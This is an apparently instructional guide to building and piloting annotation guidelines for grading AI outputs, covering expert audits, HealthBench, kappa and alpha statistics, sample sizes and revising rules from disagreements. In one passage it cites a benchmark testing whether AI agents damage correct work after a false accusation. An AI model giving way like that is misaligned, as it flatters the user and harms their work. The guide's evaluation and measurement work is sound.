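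A single index for a whole guideline can mislead, because researchers calculate it in two ways. *The content validity index* (2006) found that they often did not say which they had used. Suppose six experts rate ten criteria, approving seven unanimously and the other three by five to one. The index is 0.70 if it is the share of criteria approved unanimously, but 0.95 if it is the average share of experts who approved each criterion.

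The greater weakness is that relevance is only a small part of what an audit examines. Experts could give both of the contradictory antidepressant criteria a perfect relevance rating, since dosing is relevant to the question. They could also approve a criterion whose threshold is wrong, and they cannot rate one that is missing. An audit form therefore also needs open-ended items, such as a request that each expert write a dangerous answer that would still score well under the draft.

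### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 conversations. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to it over 11 months. They wrote most of the criteria to fit a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur in many conversations, including one about referral to emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews. About 85% of those criteria were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described something the answer should avoid.

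Physicians also applied the consensus criteria themselves. They gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 AI answers, about two per answer, and did not always agree. Researchers can test an automatic grader against these grades and use them to find criteria that physicians interpret differently.

HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and covers questions that clinicians ask in their own work. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes how OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties. Specialists adjudicated, and some cases are deliberate attempts to make a model fail. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) also mentions several levels of physician scoring.

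Physicians' own answers to these tasks scored 0.437 out of 1, below the 0.481 of the language model GPT-5.4. The physicians may have left out things that matter, or the criteria may demand more than a competent colleague would normally write. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI raised a similar caution about the first HealthBench, because doctors do not usually write chatbot-style answers. Any team can run this check on a small scale by asking a few practitioners to answer some items without seeing the rubric. If good practitioners keep failing a criterion, the experts should explain why it deserves its points.

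*GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted criteria without a transparent reason or a formal link to evidence. GAPS takes its own criteria from clinical guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to relying on guidelines as well. They point out that guidelines are human summaries that can hide uncertainty and differences between patients, and they want evaluations to use data on patients' outcomes after treatment. Such data will not exist for every criterion, but an audit record can at least state whether a criterion is based on outcome data, a published guideline or the reviewers' opinion. It should also give the guideline's date, because the next edition may make the criterion wrong.

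### From interviews to written standards

Experts can also contribute before there is a draft. Forum AI, a company that builds expert-based evaluations, starts with interviews. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes several hundred hours of interviews with senior people such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders.

The interviewers show several experts the same AI answers and ask them to explain their judgements in detail, including which features of an answer mattered, how it compares with others, and what change would have altered the verdict. Staff then compare the transcripts for reasoning that recurs across experts, so that one person's opinion does not become a rule. They turn these patterns into draft standards, each with a set of categories or an ordered scale and a space for the rater's reason. They revise the drafts using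 concrete examples until outside experts can apply them consistently, and later test them with raters who did not help write them.

For AI answers about the news, the process produced a standard for the quality of cited sources. A rater assigns each source to one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. The rater also marks whether a state controls the outlet. Russia's RT is marked as state-controlled, but the BBC is not, because it keeps its editorial independence despite receiving public money. A layperson who went by funding alone would mark both as state-controlled. A formula from the same experts combines the type and the mark into a score from 0 to 100.

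### Do the experts make a measurable difference?

Goldfarb and colleagues tested how well an AI judge that used these standards identified bad sources. For comparison, they asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to each write their own rubric from a short task description and some examples. The judge with expert standards agreed with the expert labels at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's rubric and 0.03 for Claude Code's.

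Several differences between the systems could have contributed to the large gap. The expert-guided judge was repeatedly adjusted against expert gold labels, though the final test used other items. The two agents saw no gold labels and had one chance to revise. They also built their own scales from 1 to 5, while the definition of a bad source came largely from the experts' categories, such as commercial, informal and state-controlled. An agent with a reasonable but different idea of a bad source would score poorly. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because expert evaluation is its business.

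The advantage was smaller on other measures. The expert-guided judge's ranking of individual sources had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.27 for Claude Code and 0.59 for Codex. For the overall quality of the sources in an answer, the expert-guided judge reached only 0.37, compared with 0.14 for Claude Code and 0.16 for Codex.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's grading with and without a rubric written by a finance professional. The model judged financial models built by AI agents, which are large spreadsheets that forecast a company's results or value an acquisition. The correlation between the judge's scores and human grades was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. The share of the variation in human grades that the judge's scores account for (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from about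 4% to 39%. The judge still scored the AI's work higher than people did.

This experiment also changed more than one thing. Without the rubric, the judge gave a single score from 0 to 100, following brief instructions written by someone with no financial expertise. With the rubric, it graded the spreadsheet category by category, using as many as 140 criteria. That extra detail could have helped the judge no matter who wrote the rubric. The human graders had used the same rubric, so the judge was likely to agree with them somewhat more even if the rubric emphasised the wrong things. The grades also covered only ten tasks.

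In both studies, a judge's ratings came closer to people's when both used the same written standards. Neither study shows that experts had to write those standards. A fairer test would add an equally detailed rubric written by a well-informed layperson, tune every judge on the same gold labels, and compare the results with the ratings of experts who had used neither rubric. Goldfarb and colleagues plan further experiments to isolate the experts' contribution. For now, the specific corrections in the Japanese audit are better evidence that experts matter. A layperson could have noticed that a reward and a penalty for caffeine conflicted, but would have had to look up how much caffeine is acceptable and might not have known which source to trust.

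### Who counts as an expert?

A job title is a rough guide to expertise. Goldfarb and colleagues prefer people whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge, and they give candidates pre-scored and ambiguous cases to see how carefully they reason. They cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable where a field has regular patterns and people can learn them through long practice with feedback. Emergency physicians, for example, often find out whether a diagnosis was right. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that judging sensitive content may also meet these conditions. This is more doubtful for political neutrality, because no later event shows whether an answer about the news was neutral. They acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about their definition of political neutrality.

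The required expertise can also be narrower than a profession. Most of the people who graded the AI's spreadsheets for Krumdick and colleagues had finance degrees and two or three years of experience working with financial data, but they had mainly built templates rather than complete models. Their scores correlated at 0.965 with a lead expert's, although a finance analyst had guided them and checked their scorecards. The remaining disagreements were seldom about the numbers and mostly about whether someone else could verify and maintain the spreadsheet, which people learn to judge by building and inheriting such models.

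The Japanese medical project gave each specialist a mix of general cases and cases from their own field. It planned an hour of physicians' time per consultation, with 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of two reviewers, and paid about 11,000 yen per case. A team with less money could use specialists only for criteria that carry heavy penalties or contain a threshold, and have a generalist check the rest.

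It is unclear whether another panel would write a different guideline, and Goldfarb and colleagues say the same of their own standards. The Japanese records suggest that it often would, at least in details. When two physicians judged whether a translated rubric needed no changes, minor changes or major changes, they agreed in only 43 of 80 cases. One reviewer considered the criterion "The response has no factually incorrect information" impossible to judge and wanted to delete it, but the group that made the final decisions kept it.

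Some differences between panels are legitimate. A Brazilian panel should require a Brazilian emergency number, and a guideline can handle this by naming the country it is for. Disagreement about what counts as a dangerous answer is more worrying when both panels come from the same country and specialty. A team with six experts can test for this by splitting them into two groups of three, having each group audit the same draft separately, and scoring a few dozen answers with both revised versions. If the scores differ little, the choice of experts probably matters little for those answers. If they differ a lot on some criteria, those criteria depend on which experts did the audit, and the team needs outside evidence or more experts for them.

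## How is a blind pilot run, and how is agreement measured?

In a blind pilot, two or more annotators separately label the same small set of AI outputs, using only the written guideline. This tests what Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised the alpha statistic, calls replicability. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he distinguishes it from stability, which is whether one person repeats their own labels on another day, and from accuracy, which is whether labels match a trusted standard. A pilot cannot measure accuracy because the project has no such standard yet.

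### Running a round

The team freezes the guideline before the round begins. If somebody rewrites a rule halfway through, nobody can tell which version the agreement figure describes. The round then runs as follows:

1. A coordinator chooses the items and removes the names of the models that wrote them. Two annotators who both admire a certain model might otherwise agree on a high score for reasons unrelated to the guideline.
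2. Each annotator receives the items in a different random order. People may become harsher when they are tired or have just read several bad answers, and with a shared order they would do so on the same items, which would raise their agreement.
3. The annotators work alone and cannot see each other's labels. They send questions to the coordinator, who records them and leaves them unanswered until the round is over, since most questions point to a gap in the text.
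4. With each label, the annotator writes a short reason that names the rule and the passage it applies to.
5. The coordinator locks the labels and computes agreement for each dimension.
6. Only then do the annotators meet to discuss their differences.

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, followed a similar routine to study AI advice that comforts users without helping them. They scored 4,134 responses from 18 models without knowing which model had written each one. After calibrating on ten shared responses, they worked in batches of at most 20. They scored three dimensions in a fixed order and could not change earlier scores, so a bad impression on the last dimension could not lower the score on the first.

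They required a written reason only for extreme scores. Requiring one for every label takes longer, but it is practical for a pilot of 50 items and shows when annotators chose the same label for different reasons. Two annotators may both give some financial advice a 1 for accuracy, one because it misstates an interest rate and the other because it leaves out a fee. Their labels match, but each annotator may have missed the error the other found, or they may be following different rules.

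Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when annotators know each other well, have a stake in the outcome, or have had thorough but undocumented training. Artstein and Poesio make the same point in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* about long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the research is for. A pilot needs at least two annotators. Krippendorff asks for three or more in his textbook, and a third makes it less likely that everyone shares the same odd reading of a rule.

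### Which items to use

Borderline items help expose faults in a guideline, and randomly chosen items show how often annotators will agree in normal use. Suppose that a tenth of a project's items are borderline, and that two annotators agree on 60% of those and 95% of the rest. A random pilot of 50 items would include about five borderline ones and produce about four disagreements, which gives the team little to learn from. A pilot of 50 borderline items would produce about 20 disagreements, but its 60% agreement rate would underestimate the 91.5% expected across the full project.

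Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require a random sample, or something close to one, for any figure meant to describe the whole collection. A team that also wants to measure agreement on borderline items can label 25 random items and 25 borderline ones, mix them so annotators cannot tell which are which, and report the two groups separately. It should keep the same proportions in later rounds. Otherwise, agreement may rise only because the items are easier.

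A random sample can also miss a subject or label entirely. To avoid this in one check with outside raters, Ariel and Laban took about five responses for every combination of subject area and scenario type, 191 in all. Taking equal numbers ensures that every combination is covered, but the overall agreement then describes a collection in which all combinations are equally common.

Each round needs new items, because annotators remember what they decided about the items they discussed, and the revised guideline may include some of those items as anchors. High agreement on reused items could therefore come from remembering decisions or copying examples, and would be weak evidence that annotators will agree on new items. A team that expects three rounds of 50 items should set aside 150 at the start, plus more for the later test with new annotators. It can include a few old items in a new round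 to measure stability, as long as it leaves them out of the main agreement figure.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose annotators A and B score 50 answers for accuracy on a 0/1/2 scale:

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 0** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **A gives 1** | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| **A gives 2** | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total for B** | 12 | 18 | 20 | 50 |

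Raw agreement is the share of items with matching labels, which lie on the diagonal: (8 + 12 + 15) / 50 = 0.70.

Some of those matches would occur even if neither annotator read the answers. A gives a 0 to 20% of the items and B to 24%. If they handed out these scores at random, both would choose 0 on 0.20 × 0.24 = 4.8% of the items. The same calculation gives 14.4% for a score of 1 and 16% for a score of 2. The total is the chance agreement, 0.352. Cohen's kappa compares the two figures:

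kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.352) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.54. The annotators' agreement exceeded chance by 0.348, which is 54% of the maximum possible excess of 0.648. Kappa is negative when annotators agree less often than they would by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement makes figures from different scales easier to compare. Two people who choose labels at random, with each label equally likely, will agree half the time when there are two labels and a third of the time when there are three.

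### Quadratic weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 1 against a 2. On an ordered scale, the larger gap usually matters more. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a one-point difference costs 1 and a two-point difference costs 4:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

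In the table, the scores differ by one point on 14 items and by two points on one item. The total penalty is 14 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 18, or 0.36 per item. If scores were assigned at random in the same proportions as before, they would differ by one point on 47.2% of items and by two on 17.6%, for an average penalty of 0.472 + 4 × 0.176 = 1.176. The result is 1 − 0.36 / 1.176 = 0.69.

The figure for the same labels is well above 0.54 because nearly all the disagreements are near misses. The difference can be even larger. When five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, Hayes and Krippendorff obtained 0.76 with a statistic that gives credit for near misses and 0.48 with one that does not.

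The quadratic weights assume that every one-point step is equally serious, which may be false. On the LogicScore scale for simulated investors, a 0 normally means a hard conflict with the account data, while the difference between 1 and 2 is a matter of degree. A team can check each boundary separately by merging the scores on either side of it. In the table above, kappa is 0.65 for 0 against anything higher and 0.58 for 2 against anything lower. The line between 1 and 2 is therefore somewhat less clear to these annotators, so its definition is a good place to start revising.

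### Krippendorff's alpha

Both kappas above compare two people who have labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more annotators and gaps in the labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement in alpha is the average disagreement over all possible pairs of labels, after pooling the labels from all annotators. The 50 items in the table have 100 labels, of which 22 are zeros, 38 are ones and 40 are twos. The average squared difference over all pairs of these labels is 1.187, and the observed average is still 0.36, so alpha is 1 − 0.36 / 1.187 = 0.70. If the calculation ignores the order of the scores and counts every mismatch as 1, alpha is 0.54.

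Alpha handles missing labels by weighting the comparisons between annotators so that each item counts in proportion to its number of labels. Without this correction, items with more labels would count for too much, because three labels give three comparisons and four give six. An item with only one label is left out because there is nothing to compare. In Krippendorff's example, four people label 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports whether the labels were treated as categories, ranks or numbers.

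Kappa and alpha also differ in how they treat one annotator being stricter than the other. Kappa builds that difference into its estimate of chance agreement, while alpha counts it as unreliability. Hayes and Krippendorff consider kappa's treatment a serious defect. Artstein and Poesio also favour measures like alpha for predicting how consistently other people would label, but find that the choice rarely changes the result by much. In the table, kappa is 0.537 and the unordered version of alpha is 0.541. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, describes the two as mathematically equivalent for two annotators with complete labels, which is nearly but not exactly true.

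Quadratic weighted kappa is adequate for a pilot with two annotators and an ordered scale. Alpha is better if a third annotator labels only part of the set.

### When one label is rare

Safety criteria often produce a lopsided table, because most outputs pass. Suppose two annotators judge 100 answers:

| | B passes | B fails | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
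| **Total for B** | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 96% of the answers. Each of them passes 96% of the answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.923. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.48. If passes and fails had been equally common, with 48 joint passes, 48 joint fails and the same four disagreements, kappa would have been 0.92.

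Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, as in such a table, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. A failed four answers and B failed two of those four, a share of 0.50. This is much more informative than 96% about how well they recognise a dangerous answer together.

An extreme case shows why the correction is fair. Suppose B had become bored and passed all 100 answers, while A still failed four. They would again agree on 96, but B's labels would contain no information about which answers were dangerous, and kappa would be 0.

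The same effect appears in real projects. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 365 tasks that test whether AI agents damage correct work after a false accusation. Two reviewers decided whether each task was fit for release and agreed on 340 of them, or 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.64. Those two figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 81% of the tasks by chance.

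Some researchers consider kappa too harsh in these cases and use Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. James describes it as more stable when labels are unbalanced, and notes that some language-technology studies report it beside kappa. AC1 is 0.96 for the table above, but it is also 0.96 when B passes everything, so it would not show a team that one of its annotators never finds a dangerous answer. It is safest to report the four counts themselves, so that readers can see that the whole result depends on six answers.

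With so few fails, a single label can also change kappa a great deal. Kappa would have been 0.26 if B had passed one of the two answers that both annotators failed, and 0.65 if B had failed one more of the answers that A failed.

### Confidence intervals and the number of items

Even with balanced labels, a pilot of 50 items gives only a rough estimate. A different 50 items would have produced a different kappa, and a confidence interval shows how different it could plausibly have been. A simple approximation, suitable for large samples, gives the standard error of kappa:

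standard error = √[raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / number of items] / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 0/1/2 table, the standard error of kappa is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) / 0.648 = 0.10. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the kappa of 0.54, from 0.34 to 0.73. If the next round gave a kappa of 0.62, the team could not conclude that its revision had helped. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many items, or 200.

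Researchers usually calculate an interval for alpha with the *bootstrap*. A computer draws a random sample from the existing labels, with replacement, calculates alpha, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the study of newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff found an alpha of 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated a probability of about 1% that the true value was below 0.70 and 95% that it was below 0.80, so the labels almost certainly met a minimum of 0.70 but almost certainly not one of 0.80.

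Their interval may be too narrow because they resampled pairs of judgements as if the pairs were independent, although many concerned the same article. Resampling whole articles avoids this problem.

Testing whether agreement exceeds chance adds very little. Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, called such a result trivial because anyone who measures reliability expects much more. It is more useful to compare agreement with the lowest level the project can accept.

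The number of items needed for that comparison depends on the minimum and on the rarest label. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a program for coding texts, gives sample sizes based on a formula by Bloch and Kraemer that Krippendorff adopted. For two annotators it is:

number of items = 2z² × [(1 + a)(3 − a) / (4p(1 − p)(1 − a)) − a]

In this formula, *a* is the minimum alpha and *p* is the share of items with the label in question. For a 5% risk of accepting labels whose true alpha is below the minimum, *z* is 1.65. With four equally common labels, *p* is 0.25, and the formula gives 81 items for a minimum of 0.667 and 139 for a minimum of 0.80. For a label on only 4% of items, such as the safety fails above, a minimum of 0.80 would require about 700 items.

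ATLAS.ti adds a rule of thumb that each label should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. For a label used on 4% of items, this requires an even larger sample. Two annotators would both choose the label by chance on 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of items, so the team would need 3,125 items to expect five such agreements.

Most projects can't do that for a pilot, but they can add answers that someone already suspects of failing, so that annotators have perhaps 30 fails to judge instead of four. This gives much better evidence on whether annotators recognise a fail. Adding fails changes the chance agreement, so the kappa from this set no longer describes ordinary use, and the team should report it separately from the kappa for the random items.

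These calculations suggest that 30 to 50 varied items are enough to find the worst faults in an early draft, since one clear disagreement can reveal an ambiguous sentence. Showing that annotators reach a certain level of agreement using the final guideline takes 100 to 200 items, or more if an important label is rare.

### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Many papers treat a kappa or alpha above 0.80 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace both numbers to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, whose discussion of 0.67 they call "highly tentative and cautious". Jean Carletta introduced the thresholds to computational linguistics in a 1996 article, and researchers in the field have aimed for them ever since. By 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.80 a "pretty low standard".

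Other fields use different thresholds. Medical researchers often follow Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which values from 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate and those from 0.6 to 0.8 are substantial. Kimberly Neuendorf concluded in her 2002 textbook on content analysis that everyone would accept 0.90 and most people would accept 0.80, but that there was great disagreement about anything lower. The kappa of 0.54 from the worked table would be respectable in some medical journals, though Krippendorff would consider it too low.

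The thresholds are conventions; nobody derived them from the harm that unreliable labels cause. They also stay the same whichever statistic a team chooses. In the worked table, the same labels for 50 items miss the 0.67 threshold with ordinary kappa but meet it with quadratic weighted kappa. A rare label can also lower kappa.

Whether annotators' errors are random or consistent matters as well as how often they disagree. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which Reidsma and Carletta trained a program on imperfect labels. Random errors did little damage even when agreement was low, while consistent errors could do harm even when agreement was high, because the program learned them. Similarly, when people compare models, random slips should largely cancel out over hundreds of answers, but an annotator who always marks down long answers will penalise whichever model writes at length.

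A team can work out a threshold for its own purpose by calculating the project's main result, such as a ranking of models, once with A's labels and once with B's. If the ranking changes, agreement is too low for that use, whatever the value of the statistic. ATLAS.ti advises a stricter limit than 0.80 whenever errors could endanger someone's life, which would include labels that decide whether a medical system is safe to release. The team still has to choose its limit before it sees the results, as Burleigh recommends.

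### Agreement before and after a discussion

Agreement usually rises after annotators have talked, so a rise may not be due to the revised guideline. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a rise in a study of why language models make mistakes. The study traced wrong words in a model's output back to the parts of the prompt that favoured them. Two annotators then judged separately whether a heat map of the prompt explained the mistake, only a more detailed graph of the model's internal states did, or neither did. For the mistakes they could explain, they also recorded whether the pattern was too little weight on relevant words, too much on irrelevant ones, or both.

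After a first round, the annotators met to align their definitions and resolve ambiguities. They then labelled a second round, which contained only coding problems. The table shows raw agreement, with 95% confidence intervals for the coding problems:

| Label | Problems | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What explained the mistake | Following instructions | 71.4% of 21 | not repeated |
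| | Mathematics | 50.0% of 16 | not repeated |
| | Coding | 47.4% of 19 (27.3–68.3%) | 88.2% of 34 (73.4–95.3%) |
| Pattern of the mistake | Following instructions | 38.9% of 18 | not repeated |
| | Mathematics | 40.0% of 5 | not repeated |
| | Coding | 58.3% of 12 (32.0–80.7%) | 83.3% of 24 (64.1–93.3%) |

The two intervals for coding do not overlap for the explanation of the mistake, so the rise in agreement is probably more than luck in the choice of items. They overlap a good deal for the pattern, so the evidence of a rise there is weak. Both comparisons use raw agreement, which would have risen somewhat if one category was more common in the second round. It is unclear from the appendix with these figures whether the 34 coding problems included the original 19, which the annotators might have remembered.

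Even a real rise in agreement can have several causes. The written definitions may have become clearer, the annotators may have had more practice, or they may have settled on interpretations that nobody wrote down. Krippendorff counts discussion of the instructions among the practices that inflate agreement.

Annotators need to discuss their disagreements, because a team cannot repair a guideline without knowing why they disagreed. They also have to write every decision from the meeting into the guideline. A second pair of annotators can then label the same new items using only the revised version. If their agreement is as high as that of the pair who attended the meeting, the revised text probably caused the improvement. If it stays near 50%, most of the improvement came from the conversation or from practice.

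### When to stop

A team needs a rule for ending the pilot, or it will tend to stop after whichever round looks good. A sensible rule is to stop once every dimension reaches its own minimum agreement, agreement is stable over two rounds, and the latest round has produced no new kind of disagreement.

Each dimension needs a separate figure because an average can hide a weak one. Ariel and Laban report separate weighted kappas for the two authors who scored the AI advice: 0.91 for whether a response advanced the user's goal, 0.91 for whether it acknowledged practical obstacles, and 0.76 for how far comfort had displaced useful content. The average of 0.86 would have passed a threshold of 0.80, but the third dimension, which the benchmark exists to measure, would have failed.

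Stability is difficult to judge from small rounds. Kappas of 0.72 and 0.78 in successive rounds could reflect no change, a real improvement or a slight decline. The most useful final round keeps the guideline unchanged and uses new items. The team can then combine the last two rounds, which halves the variance of the estimate, and check whether the lower end of the confidence interval is still acceptable. After even a small revision, the team can combine only rounds that used the new version, because a sentence that resolves one ambiguity may create another.

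To apply the third condition, the coordinator keeps a list of the kinds of disagreement, such as confusion over whether a missing warning affects accuracy or safety. If the same kind recurs, the last revision did not work, and if a new kind appears, the pilot has not yet covered every situation the guideline must handle.

A pilot round that finds no problems is only moderately reassuring. If a problem affects one item in 20, a random sample of 50 items will miss it about 8% of the time. If it affects one item in 50, the sample will miss it 36% of the time, and two rounds of 50 will both miss it 13% of the time. Annotators should therefore keep recording reasons and doubtful cases when full labelling begins.

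Sometimes agreement on a dimension stops improving while still well below the minimum. Another round of small corrections is then unlikely to help, and the team has to find out whether the cause is the wording, the scale, the annotators or a real difference of opinion about the outputs.

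## What do disagreements reveal, and how is the guideline revised?

An agreement figure shows how often two annotators differ, but a team has to know why they differ before it can revise anything. Suppose a user asks an AI system what to take for a headache, and the system recommends ibuprofen. One annotator scores the answer 2 for safety and the other scores it 1. Any of six causes could explain the gap:

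| Cause | What could have happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One annotator overlooked a sentence with the wrong dose | Correct the label; retrain the annotator or shorten sessions if slips recur |
| Missing rule | The guideline has no rule for answers that omit a warning | Add a rule |
| Unclear boundary | Both noticed a missing warning, but only one thought it serious enough to lower the score | Define the boundary, merge the two scores, or split a category that mixes different things |
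| Missing information | The user did not mention their age or other medicines | Supply the context, or add a rule for items without it |
| Lack of knowledge | The user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and one annotator does not know that ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding | Put the fact in the guideline, or find an annotator who knows the subject |
| Difference of judgement | Both know the risks but disagree about how cautious an AI system should be | Accept the difference and record it, or adopt one policy for the project |

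A remedy for one cause of disagreement rarely helps with another. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research by Zhang and others (2025) on managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error. The managers rejected large amounts of work and refused to pay for it, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from ambiguous instructions or items that lacked information.

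Other classifications divide the sources of disagreement differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adapts one by Aroyo and Welty, which has only three: ambiguous content, unclear guidelines and differences between annotators. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, separate ambiguous instructions from items that contain too little information. They also include the wrong kind of annotator, such as a language model that supplies ratings when the project was meant to collect human preferences. When revising a guideline, it helps to divide ambiguous instructions further into missing rules, which need to be added, and unclear boundaries, which need to be reworded.

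### Finding the cause

The coordinator first reads the reasons the annotators wrote during the pilot. Before any discussion, each annotator labels the disputed items again, mixed with some undisputed ones so that seeing an item again does not reveal that it was disputed. If one annotator now gives the other's score and can name what they missed the first time, the cause was probably a slip. If they change the score but cannot explain why, the item may be close to the boundary between two scores.

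Few projects collect repeat labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey by Abercrombie and others that found repeat labels reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research. Repeat labels take little extra work, and they distinguish annotators who contradict their own earlier labels from annotators who consistently disagree with each other, which an agreement figure alone does not do.

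When both annotators keep their scores, the coordinator asks each of them which sentence of the guideline they relied on and what fact would change their mind. If neither can point to a sentence, the guideline is missing a rule. If both point to the same definition but interpret it differently, its boundary is unclear. The deciding fact may be a detail about the user that the item doesn't include, or textbook knowledge that one annotator lacked. If they agree on the facts and on what the rule means but still choose different scores, the disagreement is a real difference of judgement.

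Sometimes the team had removed the missing information from the original material. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had crowd workers judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Removing the web formatting would have made the text easier to read, but it would also have hidden which clauses were in bold or in small type.

Some causes of disagreement become visible only across many items. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a project on enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. One annotator's errors clustered towards the end of each set, which suggested fatigue or overload, and the researchers left this person out of the final phase. A coordinator can check for this pattern by sorting each annotator's disagreements by the order in which they annotated the items.

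### Reading the pilot table

The pilot of 50 answers in the previous section produced 15 disagreements about accuracy:

| A's score | B's score | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

The single two-point disagreement is worth reading first, because it more likely came from a slip, or from a fact only one annotator knew, than from a vague definition. If the guideline's wording did cause it, the wording has a serious fault.

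Nine of the other 14 disagreements are between 1 and 2. A was stricter on five of these answers and B on four, so neither is generally harsher. This near-even split suggests that the boundary between 1 and 2 moves, perhaps with the type of error in the answer. If A had been stricter on all nine, each annotator would probably have had a steady boundary, but in a different place.

The boundary between 0 and 1 is almost as unclear as the one between 1 and 2. Both annotators gave a 1 or a 2 to 36 answers and differed on nine of them (25%), while both gave a 0 or a 1 to 25 answers and differed on five (20%). The boundary between 1 and 2 causes more disagreements mainly because more answers lie near it. A rule that settled those nine cases would still help more, raising raw agreement from 70% to 88%, while a rule that settled the other five would raise it to 80%.

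### Drafting a rule and re-scoring an item

Suppose the answers are about personal finance, and the draft defines 2 as "accurate" and 1 as "mostly accurate". The written reasons show that the annotators usually differed over a wrong figure in an otherwise sound answer. A revised definition could be:

- **2:** No factual statement is wrong. A figure described as approximate counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value.
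- **1:** At least one factual statement is wrong, but correcting every error would leave the advice unchanged.
- **0:** Correcting the errors would change the advice.
- Omissions do not affect this score. Score them under completeness.

One of the nine answers is to a user who owes $3,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and asks whether to pay it off or put the money into a savings account at 4%. The AI system recommends paying off the card and adds that the debt costs "about $500 a year". A gave this a 2 because the advice was right, and B gave it a 1 because the figure was wrong.

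A year's simple interest on $3,000 at 22% is $660. The stated figure is 24% too low, which is outside the 10% limit, so the answer cannot score 2. Correcting it strengthens the case for paying off the card and leaves the advice unchanged, so the score is 1. If the system had misread the rate as 2.2% and recommended saving instead, correcting the error would have reversed the advice, and the score would be 0.

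The team should then apply the new definition to all 50 answers, including the 35 the annotators agreed on. If many of the 15 answers that both annotators scored 2 now score 1, the revision has changed what the scale means as well as clarifying it, and a domain expert has to decide whether that is right. An expert should also choose the 10% limit, which would be far too loose for a drug dose.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) includes a strict version of this division of labour. A language model rewrites unclear definitions, but it is instructed to take rules only from an expert's answers to questions about the disputed items. It may use the items themselves as examples and to help interpret brief answers. It must leave open any point the expert has not settled. Human editors would benefit from the same restriction, since they may be tempted to fill a gap with a plausible rule that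 no expert has approved.

### Categories that overlap

Boundaries between unordered categories can also be unclear. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a language model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. Two people separately read 120 samples of the model's reasoning and classified the stated reason for speaking. The options were factual correction, concept definition, data provision, source identification, synthesis and reframing, and no clear type. The annotators chose the same option for only 38.3% of the samples, and their kappa was 0.21.

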